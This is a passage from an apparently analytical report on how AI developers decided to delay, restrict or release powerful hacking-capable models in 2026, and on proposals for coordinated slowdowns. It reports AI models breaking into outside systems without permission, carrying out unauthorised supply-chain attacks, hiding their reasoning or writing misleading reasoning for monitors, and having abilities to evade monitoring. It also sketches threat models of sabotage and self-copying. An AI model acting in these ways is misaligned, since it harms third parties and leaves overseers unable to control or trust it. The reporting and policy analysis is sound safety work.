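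Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better in some other tests. When researchers told Astra to attack a decoy target, such a monitor caught every successful attack. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave without being told to. On very hard tasks where attacking a decoy offered a shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of cases and Astra in none. A week after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its report that finding no failures in such tests does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

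The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Astra before the release. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it could not finish testing whether Astra would succeed at this during long tasks. It also said that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis. Although OpenAI had delayed the launch for several weeks, it released Astra before an important outside tester had finished. The release was premature if the institute considered the missing tests necessary, but its published comments do not make clear whether it did.

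### A rival that saw no need to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when they made these decisions. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

On 1 September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt harmless work, while Anthropic introduced updated models that would interrupt customers less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests.

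A better filter can interrupt users less often by letting more harmless questions through while blocking just as many dangerous ones. Anthropic's percentages do not show how its change affected dangerous requests. Still, OpenAI has a commercial reason to loosen Astra's safeguards for as long as it sells the model, because a business whose long tasks are interrupted can move them to a Claude model the same day.

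Monitoring could be an ongoing expense too. Suppose that running a model costs a third of the revenue it brings in, as in the earlier example about Anthropic, and that monitoring adds 20% to the running cost. Monitoring would then take almost $7 of every $100 in revenue, reducing the profit from about $67 to $60. OpenAI's 20% estimate was for internal work, and it said only that monitoring customers' use of Astra had a "significant compute cost".

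The August delay probably cost OpenAI less than it would have during the "code red" of December 2025, because the July launch of GPT-5.6 had revived its sales. There is no sign that customers left OpenAI during the delay.

OpenAI also had staffing reasons to pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter tests in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety charity Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he was right, the pause helped OpenAI keep people it needed for its next models, which would have offset some of the lost sales.

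### What later tests found

At the time of the release, the evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was strong, but some results pointed the other way. OpenAI's experts had set the model to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks without their guidance. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge at the top level of difficulty.

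On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published stronger evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, with strong security and no weakness planted for a model to find. Astra broke into it in every run it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute said the results showed that models' hacking ability had advanced rapidly since April, when it reported the first successful attack by a model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

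Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the test network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

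These results suggest that OpenAI was right to treat Astra as Critical in August, when it could easily have cited the mixed evidence and waited for more evidence before doing so. They do not show whether it was right to release the model in September, because the institute switched off Astra's safeguards against cyberattacks for the test, and OpenAI's case for the release depended on those safeguards.

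On 28 September the AI Security Institute also reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. OpenAI had called Astra its best-aligned model so far, based partly on tests in which it respected security limits. Both sets of results can be right, but the institute's finding makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had already found the ways in which Astra might cause harm on its own.

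### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI released Astra under the April 2025 version of the framework, and its safety report used the 2025 thresholds. The company had said in August that the framework would change, but it does not appear to have published a new version before the release.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Paused work that fell short of its new rules and continued the rest | Disputable |
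| Sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, mostly after the July incident and the August finding | By OpenAI's own judgment, from August |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient | Yes, as a procedure |
| An updated framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced an update but released Astra first | No |

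The duty to halt is the hardest to assess. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra once the model reached the threshold and resumed only after specifying what a Critical model required. Instead, it continued some training throughout August under tighter controls.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Until 1 September it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework calls for extra safeguards, not a halt, when a model is only forecast to reach that level. The company had also defined new security requirements by 18 August, and the framework does not require it to publish them as a formal standard. But this defence shows how little the duty to halt could restrain OpenAI. The company confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so it never officially had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards.

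### A real cost or a flexible rule

The case for the framework is that OpenAI acted before it was certain. It disclosed a danger that outsiders had not discovered, delayed a valuable model and slowed its research while a rival carried on. Axios quoted Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, calling the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period.

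OpenAI released Astra before it rewrote its rules, so the dates do not support the more suspicious reading that it rewrote them to allow the release. It had no need to change the text, because it had left the Critical standard blank in 2025. It filled the gap in August 2026, with a finished model waiting and a stock market listing ahead. A company in that position is likely to choose requirements it can meet in weeks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified the underlying problem the year before, when it objected that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any level of danger.

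The framework therefore probably affected how OpenAI developed Astra more than whether it released the model. The thresholds still gave staff a reason to test for hacking ability and a procedure to start when they found it, much as Anthropic's policy had pushed that company to build safeguards against biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky has warned that rigid promises can distort risk assessments. The framework's looseness may have made OpenAI more candid, because it could declare Astra Critical knowing that this might delay the release by only a few weeks.

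For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a delay became really expensive. If OpenAI had committed in 2025 not to release a Critical model until its security could withstand the most capable states, it might have faced a pause of years, like the one Anthropic decided it could not accept.

Soon afterwards, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had entered government websites without permission. The second delay is better evidence of a lasting change than the first, because it was a response to the model's behaviour and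 not to a new threshold having been crossed. But Altman had by then joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, so a rushed release would have been unusually embarrassing.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the second delay but said that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached its decision. Under such oversight, an outside body could have set the Critical standard for Astra before OpenAI had a model to sell, then decided in September whether the safeguards met it.

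## Limited release and internal use: Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI put Astra on general sale and restricted only its most advanced hacking abilities. Five months earlier, Anthropic had kept a whole model from ordinary customers for a similar reason. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

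### Why Anthropic held the model back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic's researchers worried most about what the model could do after finding a flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it could work out how to exploit flaws and link those exploits into complete attacks. Anthropic expected other developers to have such models soon and wanted defenders to get a head start.

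No promise obliged Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model makes clear that the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had loosened six weeks before. The model was the strongest Anthropic had ever made, whereas Meta had shelved Behemoth because it was weak. A developer can evidently withhold its strongest model without a binding commitment, but it can then also reverse that decision at any time.

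Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, among them Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's three big computing suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, about five times the price of its Opus models.

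### Nine weeks to a general release

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

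| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (sent / generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | None |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | The same |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Any customer | $10 / $50 |
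| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and biology organisations | $8 / $40 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking or almost any topic in biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 answered instead in fewer than 5% of sessions.

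Anthropic did not explain how safeguards that were missing on 2 June could be good enough on 9 June. It may have settled for less precise ones. On 2 June it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". This was a reasonable compromise for most customers, since a biologist with a harmless question got a weaker answer instead of none.

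The evidence that the safeguards were strong enough was good but incomplete. Outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards in general. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. Anthropic did not say whether AISI had asked for more time.

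Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. A company about to seek investors has an obvious reason to sell its best model, though nobody has produced evidence that the filing set the release date. The US government later forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend both models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by November security teams and biologists could apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes, at about a third of the original price.

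### A cheaper way to wait

A limited release can change both sides of the inequality s × d × H > m. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the developer $200 million, while its share of the harm avoided was $50 million. If the developer can earn $60 million that month from selected customers, the cost of waiting falls to $140 million, which still exceeds $50 million. But if those customers also repair many of the flaws that the model could exploit, so that a month cuts the probability of harm by three percentage points instead of one, the developer's share of the harm avoided rises to $150 million and it would gain by waiting.

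Anthropic has not published how much it earned from Glasswing, and the free credits must have kept that revenue low at first. But Anthropic's total revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, when its best model was on general sale for only the last three weeks. Revenue might have grown even faster with an earlier release, but a developer with other popular models can evidently withhold its strongest one for two months and still grow quickly.

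Anthropic may also have lost less by waiting because computing power was short. When it released Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure it could meet demand. If chips were equally scarce in April, a general release of Mythos Preview would have taken some away from customers already paying for other models.

A limited release also lets a developer show investors that it is making progress. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) observed that awe at the model was good for business and would make Anthropic more attractive if it went public. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman had competing models to sell, but the charge deserves an answer because a developer could exaggerate a danger to attract attention.

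Independent evidence largely supports Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them on exploiting known flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% range 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, since Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. A warning can be both accurate and good publicity, and a developer gives up less by being cautious if caution impresses customers and investors.

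Defenders used the extra time, and by June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic identified checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck, so the number found overstates how much safer the two months made everyone.

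### Did the announcement speed up rivals?

When a developer announces a powerful model but doesn't sell it, competitors learn what is possible and can win the customers it leaves unserved. Aragon Research's *Mythos*, a consultancy note, said Google and OpenAI must match the model's security skills or risk their standing as leading developers. If they took such advice, Anthropic's caution, which was meant to delay the danger, could have brought it on sooner.

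Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes the release as a direct answer to Glasswing, but OpenAI already had similar plans. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a model that might match Mythos, and a security system for a small group of partners.

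A comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared the same month. In tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, while the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given its partners did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 well before 7 April, so it can't have built the model in response to the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a version with fewer guardrails.

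By July another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had beaten Mythos 5 in the same simulation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI, its closest rival, had taken a few weeks to come near Mythos Preview and about three months to overtake its successor, Mythos 5.

The Chinese developer Z.ai is a more likely case of imitation, because it had four months to react. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. When Z.ai compared several models on a test of writing exploits, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did better than GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But software companies had many reasons to want such a model, and there is no evidence that Z.ai would have waited if Anthropic had kept quiet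 about Mythos Preview. Anthropic could hardly have done so anyway, since a leak had revealed the model's existence in March.

Z.ai also copied some of this caution. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, which is a short delay given that it can't reverse the decision to publish.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely downloadable models are already so useful to attackers that the debate over restricting access no longer matters. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best downloadable models performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in most of 2025. This suggests that restrictions still give defenders some time. A limited release is therefore worth having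 if defenders can repair the most important flaws within a few months, though it becomes less useful as the gap narrows.

### Earning a return without selling the model

A developer can also use an expensive model internally to write software, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. If a company spends $1 billion a month on research and an unreleased model makes that research 10% more productive, internal use is worth about $100 million a month.

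As with distillation, a company can use a model internally whether or not it sells it. Internal use therefore means the company loses less by waiting only when chips are scarce, since chips that serve customers can't be used for research, or when a release would help rivals train their own models. Internal use affects the decision to train more than the decision to release, because a developer that can earn back its costs internally has a reason to build a model that it may never be able to release safely.

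A company can even get publicity from a model without releasing it. In the month Anthropic's shares began trading, one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

By then some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their employers could ever release such models safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

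The sources described two debates, one over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally, and the other over whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the dangers were.

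Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many held each view. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. The sources' fear about profit is a prediction about how their executives will act, and Mills describes no case in which an executive overruled a safety objection in order to release one of these models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is more informative than the general assurance because it came before most of the money was spent and anyone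 could use the model. Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted.

### Moving the risk indoors

METR, the testing organisation, had made the same point about internal models almost two years earlier. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety frameworks that concentrate on testing before public release. That approach suits a car or a toy, which endangers people mainly once customers have it. A powerful AI model can cause harm earlier in at least three ways:

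- Thieves can steal its weights. Even if the company stops using the model, the danger remains for as long as it keeps the weights without strong security.
- Employees can misuse it, and a few people could gain great power in secret.
- The model can pursue aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

Suppose a law requires six months of tests before a release but doesn't cover internal use. The developer loses six months of sales, while its staff can run thousands of copies of the model for their research. They may use it more heavily than they otherwise would, because the chips meant for customers are idle. The law protects the public from malicious customers but could increase the other risks.

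Limited release has a similar weakness. It suited Mythos Preview because Anthropic's main fear was that criminals would use the model for cyberattacks, and vetting keeps most criminals out. Limited release offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves while working for its own developer.

For the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff then used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do and to rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. It still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but said it was not confident it had found every such oversight.

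The accidents of July 2026 support METR's argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Claude models hacked three companies in separate tests. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both developers ran the models without safeguards they use on public versions. Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they need to know what a model can do without them. But they then need stronger barriers between the model and the internet, which a rule about releases wouldn't require.

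METR still considers tests before release necessary. It wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Waiting for those tests also takes research time from a company racing to build the next model, because its staff can't use the current one. Anthropic lost a day to its review, but a month-long review would be much harder to accept.

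Because outsiders can't easily see internal use, METR wants developers to disclose their models' dangerous abilities and how they manage them, even if they never release the models. It also calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test.

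## Proposals for developers to slow down together

If a developer delays a model and its rivals don't, it loses customers to them. This was a large part of Anthropic's case for withdrawing its promise to pause. If the rivals waited too, most of those customers would have no better model to switch to. Developers and researchers have proposed ways to slow down together since 2018, but nobody has tried one that binds the leading companies.

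### Two companies and one month

In the earlier example, a month's delay costs a developer $200 million in profit and saves it $50 million, its share of the harm avoided. Suppose $160 million of the lost profit goes to its only rival, which faces the same choice. The table gives each company's result in millions of dollars, compared with what it would earn if both released today.

| | B waits | B releases |
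|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A +10, B +10 | A −150, B +160 |
| **A releases** | A +160, B −150 | A 0, B 0 |

Each company would be $10 million better off if both waited than if both released. But A earns more by releasing no matter what B does, and the same is true for B, so both release. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait by only one company doesn't solve it, because if A waits, B releases and takes A's customers.

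Now suppose A signs a contract that requires it to wait only if B signs too. If B signs, A gains $10 million. If B refuses, A can release its model as it would have without the contract. So neither company can lose by signing.

That reasoning assumes that both companies keep the contract. After signing, either could earn $160 million instead of $10 million by releasing anyway, so each will wait only if it is confident enough that the other will. How confident it has to be depends on the penalty for cheating and on how soon it would discover that the other had cheated, since it could then release its own model. The next table assumes a 30-day month, profits that build up evenly, and a penalty only for a company that cheats while the other waits.

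| Penalty | Other company finds out | Result of cheating (millions) | Result of being cheated (millions) | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At the end of the month | +160 | −150 | Waiting never pays |
| None | After six days | +32 | −30 | Waiting never pays |
| None | After one day | +5 | −5 | 52% |
| $200 million | At the end of the month | −40 | −150 | 75% |
| $200 million | After six days | −168 | −30 | 14% |

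A $200 million penalty makes cheating unprofitable, but a company that would not learn of a rival's cheating for a month still has to be 75% sure that the rival will comply. If inspectors missed half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

Repetition also discourages cheating. If the companies face this choice every month and a single breach ends the agreement for good, a company that cheats makes an extra $150 million once but gives up $10 million in every later month. After 15 months, its losses exceed its gain. This deters a company only if it expects to be in business that long and cares about profits that far ahead.

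### Conditions that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out this problem when all three worked at OpenAI. They identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- They trust each other to cooperate.
- They gain more when both cooperate (the +10 in the first table).
- They lose less if they cooperate and the other doesn't (the −150).
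- They gain less by exploiting a rival that cooperates (the +160).
- They lose more when neither cooperates (the 0).

If liability law made each company pay for 20% of the harm instead of 10%, waiting together would earn it $60 million instead of $10 million, and waiting alone would cost it $100 million instead of $150 million. Cooperation is harder when competition is close, because a small shortcut can then decide who leads.

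Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. American nuclear plant operators set up a body that inspects plants and shares good practice, and experts generally rate it above a similar scheme in the chemical industry. One explanation is that the government's nuclear regulator can monitor the operators' scheme and impose real sanctions. Companies also need a clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. A promise to invest adequately in safety has no such line, so a company could break it unintentionally, and its rivals couldn't prove that it had.

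### A simulation of voluntary agreements

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when developers can choose whether to make a binding promise. Han later helped run the race experiment with human players.

In the simulation, 100 developers race in pairs for a prize of 10,000 units over about 100 rounds. Careful developers pay 1 unit a round for precautions. Careless ones skip them and move 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all their earnings. Developers tend to copy those who earn more.

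Two careless developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so developers as a group earn more on average by being careless when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, carelessness is so dangerous that developers learn to avoid it without any rules. Between those figures, they would all earn more by being careful, but they become careless by imitating each other.

Punishing every careless developer can help in the middle range, but it also discourages risks worth taking when disaster is unlikely. A regulator may not know in time which situation it faces. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers agree to be careful before their race starts, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then cheats is slowed down as punishment, while one that refuses can be careless without penalty.

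With this option, developers mostly did what was best for the group at every level of risk. When the risk was low, most refused to commit and took the risk. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to commit, keep the promise, punish cheats, and be careless when competing against anyone who refused to commit. At higher risks, most developers were careful without needing an agreement. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution did the punishing, but some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

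The simulation supports conditional commitments, but it counts only the developers' own earnings. If the public lost as much from each disaster as the racers did, carelessness would be worthwhile overall only when the risk of disaster was below 17%. Between 17% and 33%, developers would still refuse to commit, and everyone else would suffer. Each simulated race also has only two developers, so a developer can be careful with one rival and careless with the next. A company that sells one model to the whole market can't do that, so one large competitor's refusal to sign matters much more. Han and colleagues left agreements among larger groups for later work.

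### Three early promises

OpenAI made the first of these promises in its 2018 charter. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to be settled case by case.

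Only OpenAI has to act under this promise, and it asks for nothing in return. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that don't mind who wins take every precaution, so a developer that sincerely meant to help its rival would have little reason to skip precautions. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and a breach would damage only its reputation. By September 2026, Anthropic was at least a candidate. It presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race. The two companies kept competing. OpenAI could say that Anthropic was not close enough to success or was not the right kind of project.

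Under Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a model failing tests for dangerous abilities would trigger a pause, which is a more practical trigger. The model's developer pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They all resume only when they have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions. In the weakest, public pressure is the means of enforcement, and developers are expected to pause even without a binding agreement. The others rely on a contract between developers, an auditor that they all hire, or a law. The consequences of a breach therefore range from bad publicity to legal penalties.

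The scheme makes it easier for a developer to admit that its model is dangerous, because its rivals have to stop too. That would ease one of Holden Karnofsky's worries about Anthropic's old policy, that staff would avoid declaring a danger if it meant falling behind. But the rivals would then have a strong reason to dispute the result, and test results are often disputable, as Anthropic found with its biological tests. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities, but it is much harder to agree on which test result should stop the industry.

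Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, jointly promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to penalise a company for breaking its promise. The promises did not depend on other companies keeping theirs, so a signatory that kept its word could still lose customers to one that didn't.

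Signatories kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks better than their promise to stop if safeguards fell short. Several missed the publication deadline, but twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. However, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer requires it to stop whenever its safeguards fall short, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

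### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A saved copy of the list shows that 267 of them signed anonymously (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

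The signatories worried that AI would soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces their one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet call for a slowdown or say what should trigger the use of those tools, and the letter did not commit any company to act.

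OpenAI endorsed the request and wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic had gone a little further on 4 June, when it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories did not say what they would do if the government refused, although they had more power than they used. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Staff at several companies could make a similar threat that would take effect only if enough people at each company joined. This would be a conditional commitment that needed no executive's approval.

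### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

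| Step | Who must act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each leading developer | Give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents |
| 2 | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress |
| 3 | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as they can verify compliance |

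Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, hosting evaluators, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of them. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone, which is consistent with its policy since February. Treating the two steps differently is sensible because hosting evaluators costs much less than a long pause, so Anthropic is more likely to keep its promise. The evaluators also provide the early warning that would make the second step safer for everyone to join. Anthropic would face no fixed penalty for sending them away, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

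Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed that AI development should slow down, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. They said so in social media posts, which did not commit their companies to anything. President Trump was dismissive, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

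On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It was voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did not provide the government support for a slower pace that Amodei had asked for.

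### A common limit on training

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to define the limit that Amodei had left open. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity expresses the same score on a different scale. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

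GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

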